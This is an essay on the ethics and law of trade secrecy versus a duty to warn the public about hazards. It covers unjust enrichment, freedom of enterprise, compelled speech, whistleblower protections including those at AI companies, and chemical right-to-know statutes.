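Judges have favored this argument more than scholars have. Few scholars base all of trade secret law on it. Risch mentions one, James Hill, who did so in a 1999 article, and finds Hill's theory close to some versions of Locke's.

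### Reaping without sowing

People who argue that disclosure would let others profit unjustly take their favourite image from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative through which more than 800 daily newspapers shared the cost of gathering news. The International News Service (INS) was a commercial agency that supplied about 400 newspapers. INS copied AP stories from public bulletin boards and early editions in eastern cities, then telegraphed them west. Because of the time difference, its customers could sometimes print a story as early as the AP's western members, or earlier.

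The majority held that INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown". They called the news "quasi property", but only between the two competitors, so anyone who bought a newspaper could still tell others what was in it. On the evidence before them, they also saw nothing unfair in treating a rival's story as a tip, checking it independently and selling the result. They upheld an order that stopped INS from selling the AP's reports until the reports had lost their value as news.

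Justice Louis Brandeis voted for INS even though he thought the injustice was obvious. He pointed out that a business that follows a pioneer into a new market profits from the pioneer's work, and that the law encourages this. INS had bought its newspapers openly and broken no promise. Foreign governments had barred it from gathering war news in their countries, so an injunction might deprive innocent readers of that news. Brandeis thought legislators should decide the matter, and that they might reasonably give the AP damages without letting it stop publication.

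The AP had published its news, whereas DuPont was trying to keep its methanol process secret. In March 1969, the photographers Rolfe and Gary Christopher took sixteen aerial pictures of DuPont's unfinished plant in Beaumont, Texas, for a client they refused to name. In *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), Judge Irving Goldberg held that it is improper to learn a secret process without spending the time and money to discover it independently, unless the owner reveals it voluntarily or fails to take reasonable precautions. Under this rule, the wrong consists almost entirely of getting the information without doing the work. A law review note on the ruling, *Torts--Trade Secrets*, concludes that it leaves only three proper ways to learn a secret: reverse engineering, independent research and voluntary disclosure by the owner.

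### Does the argument assume what it has to prove?

People use work they did not pay for all the time, and usually nobody minds. Gordon (1992), in *On Owning Information*, observes that everyone's education benefits from the work of earlier generations without paying for it. She quotes a judge who refused to let the National Football League stop Delaware from running a lottery on its games. The judge noted that bakers of hot dog rolls profit from the popularity of hot dogs. Customers often gain too. Reichman (2011), in *How trade secrecy law generates a natural semicommons of innovative know-how*, says that ballpoint pens first sold in jewellery shops for $70 each and now cost 7 cents. He credits the lower price to rivals who studied other firms' products and found cheaper ways to make them.

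So a defender of the argument has to explain which gains are unjust. Losing customers to a rival doesn't make the rival's gain unjust, because the company would also lose them to a rival with a better solvent. Gordon traces the idea of correcting unjust gains to Aristotle, who held that when one person wrongs another, justice restores the balance between them. But this presupposes an account of what counts as a wrong. If the defender says the gain is unjust because the company had a right to keep the information from the rival, they have assumed the right they were trying to establish.

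The information's market value doesn't justify protecting it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the same case that property does not arise from value, and he wanted INS only to give the AP credit. The legal philosopher Felix Cohen objected in 1935, as Hettinger did later, that the value often depends on the protection it is supposed to justify.

Claeys turned to property because unjust enrichment can't define the wrongs it corrects. But a right based on property, or on the need to reward innovation, has the same limits as those arguments, and neither argument gave the solvent company a good reason to hide a warning.

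A defender may reply that the missing wrong lies in how the rival got the information, and often it does. If the rival bribed an engineer, we can see what it did wrong without a theory of information. Unjust enrichment then explains why the rival should hand over its profits even if they exceed the company's losses, which the bribery alone might not explain.

This reply is much weaker in the Christophers' case, because they had neither trespassed nor broken a promise. Goldberg was also troubled by the cost of a roof over the site, but that concern belongs to the economic case for trade secrets. The reply does not apply at all once a legislature makes the company publish, because a competitor who reads a public notice has used no improper means.

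### When should a copier pay?

Gordon offers a way to avoid the circularity without assuming that the copier did anything wrong at first. A doctor who treats an unconscious accident victim may charge afterwards. The patient did nothing wrong by receiving treatment, but would do wrong by refusing to pay. Gordon begins with the freedom to refuse to work without pay. Since nobody is entitled to an inventor's labour, she thinks the inventor has a slightly better claim to its results than someone who knowingly uses them. A copier who would still be better off after paying has little reason to complain.

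She admits that it takes a jump to get from a freedom not to work to a right to payment, and she attaches strict conditions. To have a claim based on unjust enrichment, the creator of the information must show that:

- The copier knew that somebody else claimed the information.
- The copier could have bargained for it, but the creator had no practical way to bargain with the copier.
- The copier took sales from a market that the creator served or was about to enter.
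- The creator was unlikely to get equally valuable benefits in return over time.
- The creator produced the information deliberately, beyond any legal duty, and expected to be rewarded for it or to control it.
- The creator made clear what it was claiming, or the copier knew anyway.
- There is no other reason to keep the information off the market, such as freedom of speech.

A creator who meets these conditions has a reason to ask for payment, but doesn't own the information. But Gordon did not want judges to adopt the rule, because nobody had worked out the last condition well enough. Her conditions do not affect claims for breach of contract or confidence, so the solvent company could still sue an engineer who sold its files.

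### A rival, a neighbour and a health agency

Suppose the company's test results leak, and three readers make use of them.

The rival designs a reactor around the temperature result and wins some of the company's customers. It knew whose results they were and could have offered to buy them. If the company ran the tests by choice, it has a fair claim to part of the $3 million. But if a statute required the tests, the company was only doing its duty and would have no claim under Gordon's test. The same seems right for tests the company morally owed to people it was endangering, since anyone who builds a reactor beside a town ought to find out whether it might release toxic gas. Legislators may still make rivals share the cost of compulsory tests, as they do for pesticides, without calling the rival's gain unjust.

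The neighbour who reads about the path of the gas cloud and moves to the other side of town gains safety, but she takes none of the company's profit, because she sells no solvent and the company keeps all its customers. Gordon's requirement of lost sales rules out a claim against her. The Supreme Court majority, who let newspaper readers pass on the AP's news, would not have objected to what she did either. The company is more like a driver who injures a pedestrian and then charges her for treatment than like the doctor who treated the unconscious patient, because the doctor didn't cause the accident.

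Her move could still cost the company money if other residents heard why she left and sued. But they would be suing over the reactor, and she would receive none of the money the company lost. She might gain unjustly by selling her old house at full price to a family who had not seen the file, but that gain would be at the family's expense, not the company's.

The public health agency uses the results to decide what local hospitals should stock, and saves perhaps $500,000 on studies of its own. The agency benefits from the company's work, but it doesn't compete with the company, which never expected to sell it the results. Gordon compares someone who finds an unexpected use for another person's work to a gleaner, who gathers what the harvesters have left in a corner of the field. A commercial laboratory that sold toxicity data to governments would have a much stronger complaint if the agency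 copied its reports. In the solvent company's case, taxpayers could fairly object to paying for studies of a danger that the company created.

### Has the firm enriched itself at its neighbours' expense?

The residents can reply that it is the company that profits unjustly, by keeping the secret. Suppose they would insist on a second relief valve costing $4 million if they knew about the reactor. By saying nothing, the company saves $4 million and leaves the residents with the risk. They could also cite an old maxim that the Supreme Court majority quoted in a dispute about news, though lawyers quote it more often in disputes between neighbours. It holds that people must use what is theirs without injuring what belongs to others.

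The company can make the circularity objection to this argument too. It also saves money by not building the town a swimming pool, and that saving isn't unjust. Saving money on the valve is unjust only if the company owed the residents the valve, or at least a warning. The residents can't derive that duty from unjust enrichment, but they can derive it from the duty of reasonable care, which falls on anyone who creates a serious danger, whoever profits. The company has no comparable independent justification for keeping the residents ignorant.

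The residents must also show that the company gained at their expense even if the gas never escapes. The law of restitution, which can require people to give up unjust gains, offers them some support. In *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen Co.* (1946), an egg-packing company used a man's egg-washing machine without permission, about once a week for three years. Although he had put the machine in storage and wasn't using it, the Supreme Court of Washington made the company pay for the labour it had saved. By similar reasoning, the residents might have a claim after thirty years without a leak, even if risk alone is not a harm. Their case is harder because nobody doubted that the man owned his machine, whereas philosophers still disagree about whether people have a right not to be put at risk.

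Finally, the company may not have kept the saving. If every solvent maker leaves out the second valve, competition will push prices down, and solvent buyers will receive much of the $4 million. The company would then have little to hand over, though it would still owe the town a warning. The reversed argument is therefore most useful as an answer to complaints about the cost of disclosure. The company may object that a warning will cost it $4 million because the town will demand the valve. If it owed the town the valve anyway, it is asking to keep money it should already have spent.

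### When a public warning reaches rivals

A competitor can pick up a leaflet as easily as a resident can, so the company could accept that the town should be warned and still object to the free help its rivals would get.

The simplest answer is for the firm to leave the production know-how out of the leaflet. A competitor who reads the leaflet then learns almost nothing it can sell, so there is no unjust gain to correct. This doesn't work if the warning must include a fact that reveals the process, such as the name of the gas.

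A legislature could instead publish the fact and forbid competitors to use it commercially for a few years, much as the order against INS made it wait before selling the AP's news. The AP could catch INS by reading the newspapers, but nobody outside a rival's plant can see why its engineers changed a setting, and engineers can't forget what they have read. A ban on using safety results would do harm, because a rival might have to keep running its reactor at a dangerous temperature, or pay to repeat the tests, until the ban expired. Any restriction should therefore cover only the recipe.

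The remaining possibility is to pay the company for what it loses. Reichman argues that trade secret law has traditionally protected a firm's head start, and that compensation should be based on the time an ordinary engineer would have needed to work out the secret honestly. The larger plant's process is worth $20 million a year while it stays secret. If a rival could work it out from the product in eighteen months, and naming the gas on the leaflet reduced this to twelve, the company would lose six months of its lead, or about $10 million. The leaflet reduces expected harm by $25 million a year, so it would be worth publishing even if taxpayers paid the whole $10 million.

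It would be fairer to charge the rivals, since they make the profit. The oil industry has a precedent. When a company drills and finds nothing, the neighbouring leaseholder learns that drilling its own lease may also waste money. Gordon describes "dry hole agreements", in which the neighbour promises beforehand to pay part of the cost if the well is dry. Solvent makers could likewise agree to share the cost of tests that reveal a dangerous mixture. That would reward the companies that report bad results, which the compensation scheme for pesticide studies often fails to do.

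The companies could take years to settle who owes what, as often happens in disputes over money. The town needn't wait that long for its leaflet, because its residents will receive none of the rivals' profits.

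## Does freedom of enterprise include silence about a danger?

Even if the solvent company drops its complaint about rivals who profit from its work, it can argue that it is free to run its own business and to decide what it tells other people. This argument doesn't require the company to own its test results or to show that anyone benefits from secrecy. A baker doesn't have to tell passers-by why she closed early, even if she would lose nothing by telling them.

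People who appeal to freedom of enterprise may mean any of three freedoms: to compete without showing rivals one's plans, to decide who hears one's ideas, or not to be made to speak. A company might have a good claim to one but not the others.

### Competing without showing one's plans

Article 16 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to run a business, and the German constitution protects the similar freedom to practise an occupation. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that occupational freedom covers business secrets. Rivals of Deutsche Telekom, the former state telephone monopoly, had challenged the prices it charged for using its network, and a lower court had ordered the release of documents containing its business secrets. The Constitutional Court ruled that the order violated the company's rights.

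The argument behind such rulings is simple:

- People should be free to earn a living by running a business.
- A business can't compete if its rivals can read its plans, costs and methods.
- The freedom to run a business therefore includes some freedom to keep these things from rivals.

This is a good reason to keep the solvent recipe from other solvent makers, but it hardly applies to the town, because knowing where the gas would go doesn't help a resident sell solvent. The company may answer that a warning would still cost it money, since residents might demand a second relief valve. But if every solvent maker had to warn its neighbours, the company could compete much as before.

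The EU's Court of Justice has also accepted broad limits on Article 16. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), EU law required a broadcaster that had bought exclusive rights to football matches to let other channels show short extracts in their news, for no more than the cost of providing access to the signal. The court upheld the rule because the public had an interest in information about important events. The public's interest in information about a toxic cloud seems at least as strong.

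In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill treated freedom of trade as weaker than personal freedom. He held that people are not accountable to society for conduct that concerns only themselves, but that "trade is a social act", which society may regulate because selling goods to the public affects other people's interests. He still thought governments should usually leave producers alone, since buyers who can go elsewhere do more than officials to keep goods cheap and well made. This was a prediction about results, and he said it rested on different grounds from individual liberty. The residents can't go elsewhere for a safer reactor, so the check he relied on doesn't protect them.

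Mill did not think that every loss to others justifies interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination disappoints the other candidates, but they have no right to be spared that disappointment unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A rival that loses customers to the solvent company is in the same position as the losing candidates, but a resident who breathes the gas is not, because the resident was never competing with the company.

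Kapczynski shows that American courts rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know even at the height of laissez-faire, when the Supreme Court was striking down minimum wage laws in the name of freedom of contract.

### Paine's reply to Hettinger

The business ethicist Lynn Sharp Paine defended secrecy on more personal grounds in a 1991 reply to Hettinger's article. Hettinger had treated ideas as a common pool and asked what could justify keeping people out of it. Paine rejected that starting point. She argued that ideas come from people, and that if people have any right over their ideas, it is the right to decide whether anyone else hears them. In her view, forcing people to reveal their thoughts would distort their personalities and probably change what they thought. She concluded that whoever demands disclosure should have to justify it.

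Paine then argued that telling one person an idea should not count as telling everybody. If it did, people would confide in each other much less, and friendships, medical care and businesses would suffer. Someone who accepts an idea in confidence should keep it, and others should not get it by deceit. In one of her examples, a programmer explains the code of her unusual program to a man pretending to be a customer. He should not be able to use what he learned, because the programmer never meant to give it to the world.

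This account explains parts of trade secret law that the incentive argument does not. Courts protect customer lists and price information, although firms would keep track of both anyway. They also let rivals take a product apart and copy it, which would be odd if the law's main purpose were to reward inventors. Paine compared Hettinger to someone who decides that cutlery is essentially for cutting and redesigns forks and spoons accordingly.

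Paine's argument helps the company against a rival that deceives or bribes its staff, but much less against the town. She counted facts and knowledge among the ideas people may keep to themselves, but she defended that right on the grounds that forced disclosure would invade people's minds. That reason doesn't cover a relief valve's condition, because nobody's personality depends on keeping it secret.

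Paine also accepted that some undertakings and relationships create duties to disclose, such as a seller's duty to tell customers about hidden defects and risks to health and safety. Running a dangerous reactor beside a town is at least as good a reason for such a duty, since customers can decline to buy. She expected her disagreement with Hettinger to matter most where neither confidentiality nor openness was critical to immediate human needs. But openness is critical for people in the path of a gas cloud, so the residents can meet the burden of proof even if we put it where Paine wanted it.

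### Do companies have private lives?

Paine's argument begins with an individual and her thoughts, and it isn't obvious that a corporation has thoughts. Sissela Bok's defence of secrecy raises the same doubt because it rests on human needs. Lee's page of teaching notes, *Bok*, reproduces a passage in which she wrote that without control over secrecy people "could not remain either sane or free." A company has plans and property, but it doesn't have a mind whose sanity secrecy could protect. Hettinger also doubted that a right meant to protect people's private lives could justify corporate secrets.

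American courts have generally refused to let companies sue for invasion of privacy. In *Rethinking the Rules Against Corporate Privacy Rights*, Allen (1987) found three reasons in their opinions: corporations have no feelings, privacy suits exist to compensate people for hurt feelings, and companies can already sue for trespass, defamation or theft of trade secrets. Allen thought judges had relied on these reasons too easily, because courts can give an old type of lawsuit a new purpose and people work in the offices and factories that a spy might watch. But she pointed out that a company suing over stolen technical data would be asking for something new, since successful privacy claims had involved embarrassing or intimate information.

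One of her cases, *N.O.C. v. Schaefer* (1984), is much like that of the solvent plant. A New Jersey woman suspected that the oil storage business next door was breaking regulations. She watched it from a tree house in her back yard with binoculars, a telescope and a camera, and recorded the movements of its owners and employees in a diary. She never set foot on its land, so the business could not sue her for trespass. It sued for invasion of privacy and lost. The photographers who flew over DuPont's plant also stayed off the property, but their pictures could have shown a competitor how to make methanol, whereas the woman's diary was useful mainly for finding out whether the business was obeying the law.

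The US Supreme Court took a similar view of corporate privacy in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011). The telephone company tried to keep government files about it from the public by relying on an exemption for "personal privacy" in the freedom of information law. It argued that "personal" must include corporations because the statute defined "person" to include them, but the justices unanimously disagreed.

Paine's better argument for companies was that protecting their secrets helps the people who work in them. Employers who can't rely on the courts tend to hire people they already trust, as Sherwood found in Mexico and Brazil, and Paine worried that applicants without family connections would lose out. Small firms need protection too. Paine imagined three entrepreneurs who show their cookie recipe to a possible investor, who then sells it to a multinational that can bake the cookies more cheaply. The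 entrepreneurs have a fair complaint whether or not they have incorporated. Paine left open whether a company with 100,000 employees should have the same rights as one with two.

We can avoid much of the dispute about corporations by supposing that a single chemist owns the solvent plant and keeps the test results in her diary. The town has no right to read what she wrote there about her marriage. But it would be strange for her to call the risk of her reactor gassing the neighbours a personal matter. Privacy protects people from intrusion into their own lives, and her reactor endangers other people. If a person can't use privacy to justify hiding this danger, a company can't either, however much it resembles a person.

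The employees' privacy does limit what the company should disclose, but the company could describe the state of the valves without naming the engineer who was treated for depression after inspecting them. If it withholds the whole report to protect her, it is using her privacy for its own purposes. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) describe a general tendency of this kind, in which companies push trade secret law away from competition and towards "an all-purpose seclusion doctrine".

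### Is there a general duty to volunteer information?

A defender of silence need not appeal to corporate privacy. Caulfield's doctoral dissertation, *None of Your Business Ethics* (2021), gives an example in which a customer telephones Apple's in-house architect and asks how many lamps there are in its headquarters. She knows the answer and could easily give it. Most people would say that she may politely decline, even without a particular reason.

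The example is meant to show that secrecy, unlike lying or breaking a promise, doesn't need an excuse. If secrecy were wrong by default, the architect would have to justify hiding the number of lamps, and would arguably already be at fault for not publishing it. Caulfield concludes that, by the ordinary morality between individuals, information is usually like other kinds of help. Firms may sometimes have to offer it to people in trouble, but they have no general duty to do so.

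This persuasively answers anyone who thinks that companies should reveal everything unless they have a good reason not to, but the lamps endanger nobody. If the architect knew that one of them was about to fall on the caller's head, she could no longer decline to discuss it. If Apple had hung the lamp there, Apple would owe the caller a warning. The solvent company built the reactor and profits from it, so its duty to warn is part of the duty not to injure people, which is much stricter than the duty to help them.

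To test whether the architect has a duty to send the answer, Caulfield imagines that brain implants let her do it in a thousandth of a millisecond. He still thinks she need not send it. If someone says this tiny effort excuses her, he replies that a duty so easily excused may never have existed. But by the same test, there is a duty to warn the town about the reactor, because a thousandth of a millisecond would be a ridiculous excuse for not doing so, and so would the price of a leaflet.

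Even where the argument from the lamps works, it supports a claim to silence, which the dissertation calls a privilege, but not a claim to enforcement. If a visitor counted the lamps and published the total, Apple would have no grounds for complaint.

### Compelled speech

A law that requires a warning goes further than criticising a company's silence, because it makes the company speak. In *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. The children were Jehovah's Witnesses who believed that saluting it was idol worship. We can condemn what the school did without knowing any constitutional law, because it made children profess something they did not believe and used them to express the state's message.

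The company might say that a compulsory leaflet does the same to it. But the leaflet would contain its own engineers' estimate, which the company already believes and uses to run the plant. The company would not have to declare that chemical plants are evil or that regulation is good. People value free speech partly because they need information to make up their own minds, and the company would be invoking it to keep that information from them.

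Mill, a strong defender of free speech, thought that making sellers label poisons did not violate liberty, because a buyer cannot wish not to know that a product is poisonous. He also gave the example of a man who starts to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing of the danger. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If falling is a risk but not a certainty, people should warn him and let him choose. A warning to the town would likewise respect the residents' freedom by letting them decide what to do.

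American constitutional law treats factual warnings more leniently than forced professions of belief. In *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court called an advertiser's interest in leaving out factual information "minimal". That reasoning fits the solvent plant only loosely, because the company is not advertising to the town. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law that forced pregnancy centres to post certain notices, but said that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". (xAI has argued that California's law on training data violates its freedom of speech, so far without success.)

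The compelled speech argument is much stronger when legislators dictate a judgment as well as facts. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered a rule about minerals whose sale might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The majority objected that this made a company "confess blood on its hands". The solvent company could fairly make the same objection if a law required it to call itself reckless.

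A probability is partly a judgment too, because two competent engineers might disagree about whether the chance of a release is one in a thousand or one in three thousand. A legislature can therefore ask for the company's own figure and the evidence behind it, and let the company add any explanation it likes. If officials think the company is too optimistic, they can publish a harsher warning under their own name. They would still need the company's data, but having to give test results to an inspector is quite different from having to profess a belief by saluting a flag.

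### Can an employee promise to keep quiet?

The engineers at the plant have signed confidentiality agreements, and one of them may want to warn the town when the company will not. Promises matter, and an employee who sells the recipe after promising to protect it does wrong. Lee, in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, summarises Bok's explanation: someone who pledges silence gives up "some portion of one's freedom of action." This also suggests what such a promise cannot do:

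- The engineer can give up only what belongs to her.
- The residents' claim to a warning belongs to them.
- Her promise to the company therefore leaves their claim as it was.

If I owe you $100, I can't cancel the debt by getting my sister to promise not to mention it. Mill observed that people are not held to agreements that violate the rights of third parties. The company owes the town a warning, so if it asks the engineer to conceal the danger, it is asking her to help it break that duty.

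The residents' claim is mainly against the company, and it is less clear what the engineer owes them. She may have done little to create the danger, and she could lose her career by speaking. She can be free to warn the town without being obliged to ruin herself to do it. Her promise does not give her a reason to hide the risk of a gas cloud from her neighbours, but it does give her a reason to check her facts, to raise the problem with her managers if there is time, and to leave the recipe out of any warning.

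### Whom may an employee tell?

An English court reached a similar conclusion in *Gartside v Outram* (1856). A firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing information about its business, and he said that it had been cheating its customers. Vice-Chancellor Wood held that no duty of confidence prevents "the disclosure of iniquity". If an employer announces to an employee that he will falsify the sales notes, the employee may leave and tell the deceived customers.

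The solvent company has broken no law and defrauded nobody, so a rule limited to iniquity might not help its engineer. Later English judges widened the rule. In *Initial Services v. Putterill* (1967), a sales manager gave a newspaper documents suggesting that his employer had failed to register price agreements. Lord Denning said that an employee could reveal any misconduct if the public interest required disclosure, but only to someone with a proper interest in hearing about it, usually the police or a regulator and occasionally the press.

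In *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal went further and allowed publication even though the company was not accused of wrongdoing. Two former employees of the company, which made breath-testing machines for the police, had given a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The court allowed publication because inaccurate machines might lead to wrongful convictions. The drivers at risk were third parties, not the company's customers.

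In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), another influential summary of the common law, expected courts to recognise a privilege to disclose trade secrets relevant to public health or safety, to a crime or tort, or to other matters of substantial public concern. Whether the privilege applies depends on what the information is, why the person disclosed it and how they got it. It could protect an engineer who warned the town about a danger that broke no law, but she would have to give the warning before knowing whether a court would agree that she was protected.

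Congress chose a clearer and narrower rule in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which created the immunity for confidential reports to an official or a lawyer. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, these reports must concern a suspected violation of law, and the solvent company's engineer may have none to report. The immunity applies to both federal and state trade secret law, and also covers disclosure in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements.

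Article 5 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive (EU) 2016/943) is broader. It requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Because it lists wrongdoing separately from illegal activity, the engineer could argue that wrongdoing includes concealing a serious danger even where no statute forbids it. The article also protects freedom of expression, including media freedom, and lets workers tell their representatives what they need to know to do their job as representatives.

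| Rule | What the disclosure must concern | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| *Gartside v Outram* | The employer's iniquity, such as fraud | The customers it is deceiving |
| *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* | Public health or safety, a crime or tort, or another matter of substantial public concern | No fixed list; a court decides in the circumstances |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A suspected violation of law | An official or a lawyer in confidence, or a court under seal |
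| EU Trade Secrets Directive, exception for misconduct | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | Anyone, if the purpose is to protect the general public interest |

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and the environment. A report or public disclosure that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. Employees may go straight to the authorities. They may generally go public only if the authorities have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or be unlikely to work. Officials who receive trade secrets may not use or disclose them beyond what proper follow-up requires.

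### Promises at AI companies

AI companies have asked employees to keep silent about much more than trade secrets. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have existed. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

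A promise not to criticise a company is harder to defend than a promise to keep its secrets, because it mainly protects the company's reputation. A former employee could break it by repeating something already in the newspapers, so it does not protect innovation, property or confidential relationships.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The solvent company's engineer has the same problem. The signatories asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to support open criticism by their staff, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified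 independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other processes had failed. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and, once an adequate internal process existed, should use it first.

California has since turned some of these requests into law. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the models that require the most computing power. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), these companies may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and must tell employees about their rights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting process and give monthly updates on the investigation.

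The statute also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if they do not suspect a violation of law. According to Wilson Sonsini, legislators defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, so an employee who learned of a danger to forty people would need to rely on some other law.

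The act's rule against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem, and their employer may not prevent this by contract. The rule does not cover a researcher in another department who notices something alarming, or a safety employee who goes to a newspaper. In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, so employees there can sometimes lawfully make such reports public. But the report must concern a breach, and a danger that nobody has regulated may not be one.

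### Why a company may fear leaks

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving every employee a right to publish, partly because employees make mistakes. Suppose a preliminary test at the solvent plant puts the yearly chance of a release at one in fifty, and an engineer sends that figure to the local paper. A week later her colleagues find a faulty gauge and correct the figure to one in a thousand. By then some families may have sold their houses cheaply. The true risk still justifies a warning, but the company could have given a more accurate one.

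Leaks can also mislead people even when they are accurate. An employee with a grudge might release the one bad test out of twenty, and the company might be unable to answer without publishing the other nineteen, some of which reveal its process. At an AI company, an employee who wanted to show that a model was dangerous might publish the instructions that make it dangerous.

These are reasons to control how employees disclose dangers, and the better rules already do that. An employee who has time can go to a manager or a regulator first, and can describe the danger without copying the recipe. Courts can also ask whether an employee had reasonable grounds for her belief, since a rule that protected only employees who turned out to be right would deter many of them from speaking up. A company that wants to avoid misleading leaks can publish its own accurate account of the danger, which gives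 employees much less reason to leak it.

The worry about candour is harder to answer. Paine predicted that people would leave many ideas unspoken if their only choices were to tell everyone or tell no one. An engineer who expects to see her emails in a newspaper may phone instead, or not ask an awkward question about the valves. The company would then know less about its own reactor, which could put the town in more danger.

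This is a strong reason to protect rough drafts, early guesses and the names of people who admit mistakes, but a weaker reason to hide what the company eventually learns. In American aviation, for example, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976. They describe errors and near misses, NASA removes identifying details, and anyone can search the resulting database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations if they report them promptly. Pilots can therefore admit that they nearly hit another aircraft without being publicly named, and other pilots can still find out how it happened.

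## What happened when lawmakers made firms disclose hazards?

Pilots volunteer what they know to NASA's reporting system, but a company that profits from silence has much less reason to do so. Legislators have therefore often made firms disclose dangers while letting them keep some things secret. Laws on toxic chemicals have the longest record, and some are old enough for researchers to have measured their results.

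### Where lawmakers drew the line

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), American companies can mark information as confidential when they give it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress made an exception for health and safety studies. If a study shows that a chemical damages the nerves of rats, the agency may release the study over the manufacturer's objections, but it must leave out anything that would reveal the manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

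Companies found a gap in this separation of hazard information from production know-how. *The Age of Greed* (Steinzor, 2012) describes how a company could submit such a study after replacing the chemical's name with a vague generic one and blacking out the company's own name. The public would learn that a chemical damages the nerves of rats, but not which chemical it was or who sold it. In 2010 the EPA announced that it would crack down on these confidentiality claims, and in June 2011 it published the names of more than 150 chemicals from 104 studies.

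Other claims piled up because the agency had too few staff to review them. Davis (2026) complains in *'Trade Secrets' Keep Journalists, Public in the Dark* that an unreviewed claim usually kept information secret just as well as one the EPA had approved. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most claims upfront, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company gets an extension. The earliest began to expire in June 2026. *An Environmental FOIA*, a note in the California Law Review, points out that companies still never have to justify claims about manufacturing processes.

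Workers once had very little information about the chemicals they handled. *A Hazardous Mix*, a 1988 law review note by Carle, cites a 1972 government survey that found 85,000 products whose labels gave only a trade name. For nine in ten of them, neither the workers nor their employers knew which chemicals they were using. In 1983 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the Hazard Communication Standard, which requires manufacturers to label hazardous products and supply a safety data sheet.

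A manufacturer may leave a chemical's name off the safety data sheet as a trade secret, but must still describe the danger and the precautions. In a medical emergency, it must give the name to the treating doctor or nurse immediately, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards. Outside emergencies, health professionals and workers can ask for the name in confidence if they show why they need it. In 1985 a federal appeals court made OSHA narrow the exemption so that a company could not withhold a name that competitors could discover by analysing the product.

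Carle thought a deeper weakness of the standard was that manufacturers judged whether their own products were hazardous. A manufacturer that judged its product harmless did not have to name the ingredients, so outsiders could not easily check the decision. Manufacturers might also prefer not to investigate hazards too closely, much as firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model stop testing when they must publish bad results.

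The law on what companies must tell their neighbours followed a disaster much like the one the solvent company's engineers fear. In December 1984, a runaway reaction at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, sent a cloud of methyl isocyanate over the city. PBS's *Trade Secrets* reports more than 2,000 deaths and an estimated 200,000 injuries, and later estimates of the death toll are much higher. Local doctors did not know what gas their patients had breathed or how to treat them. Eight months later, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent 134 people to hospital.

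In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments what hazardous chemicals they store. Many must also report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. A company may withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, but not the amount it releases. It has to justify the claim in writing, and anyone may petition the EPA to reject it. Even when the agency accepts a claim, it must tell the public about the chemical's health effects.

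The closest American equivalent of the solvent plant's evacuation map comes from a 1990 law that requires many chemical plants to work out how far a gas cloud would travel in the worst case. Congress restricted access to these studies in 1999 because it feared that terrorists, rather than competitors, would use them. In government reading rooms, people can still read the studies for plants that threaten the area where they live or work, and up to ten others a month.

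Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information, an authority may refuse a request in order to protect commercial secrets, but must release information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. EU law is stricter and does not allow the authority to weigh a company's commercial interests against disclosure when the information concerns emissions.

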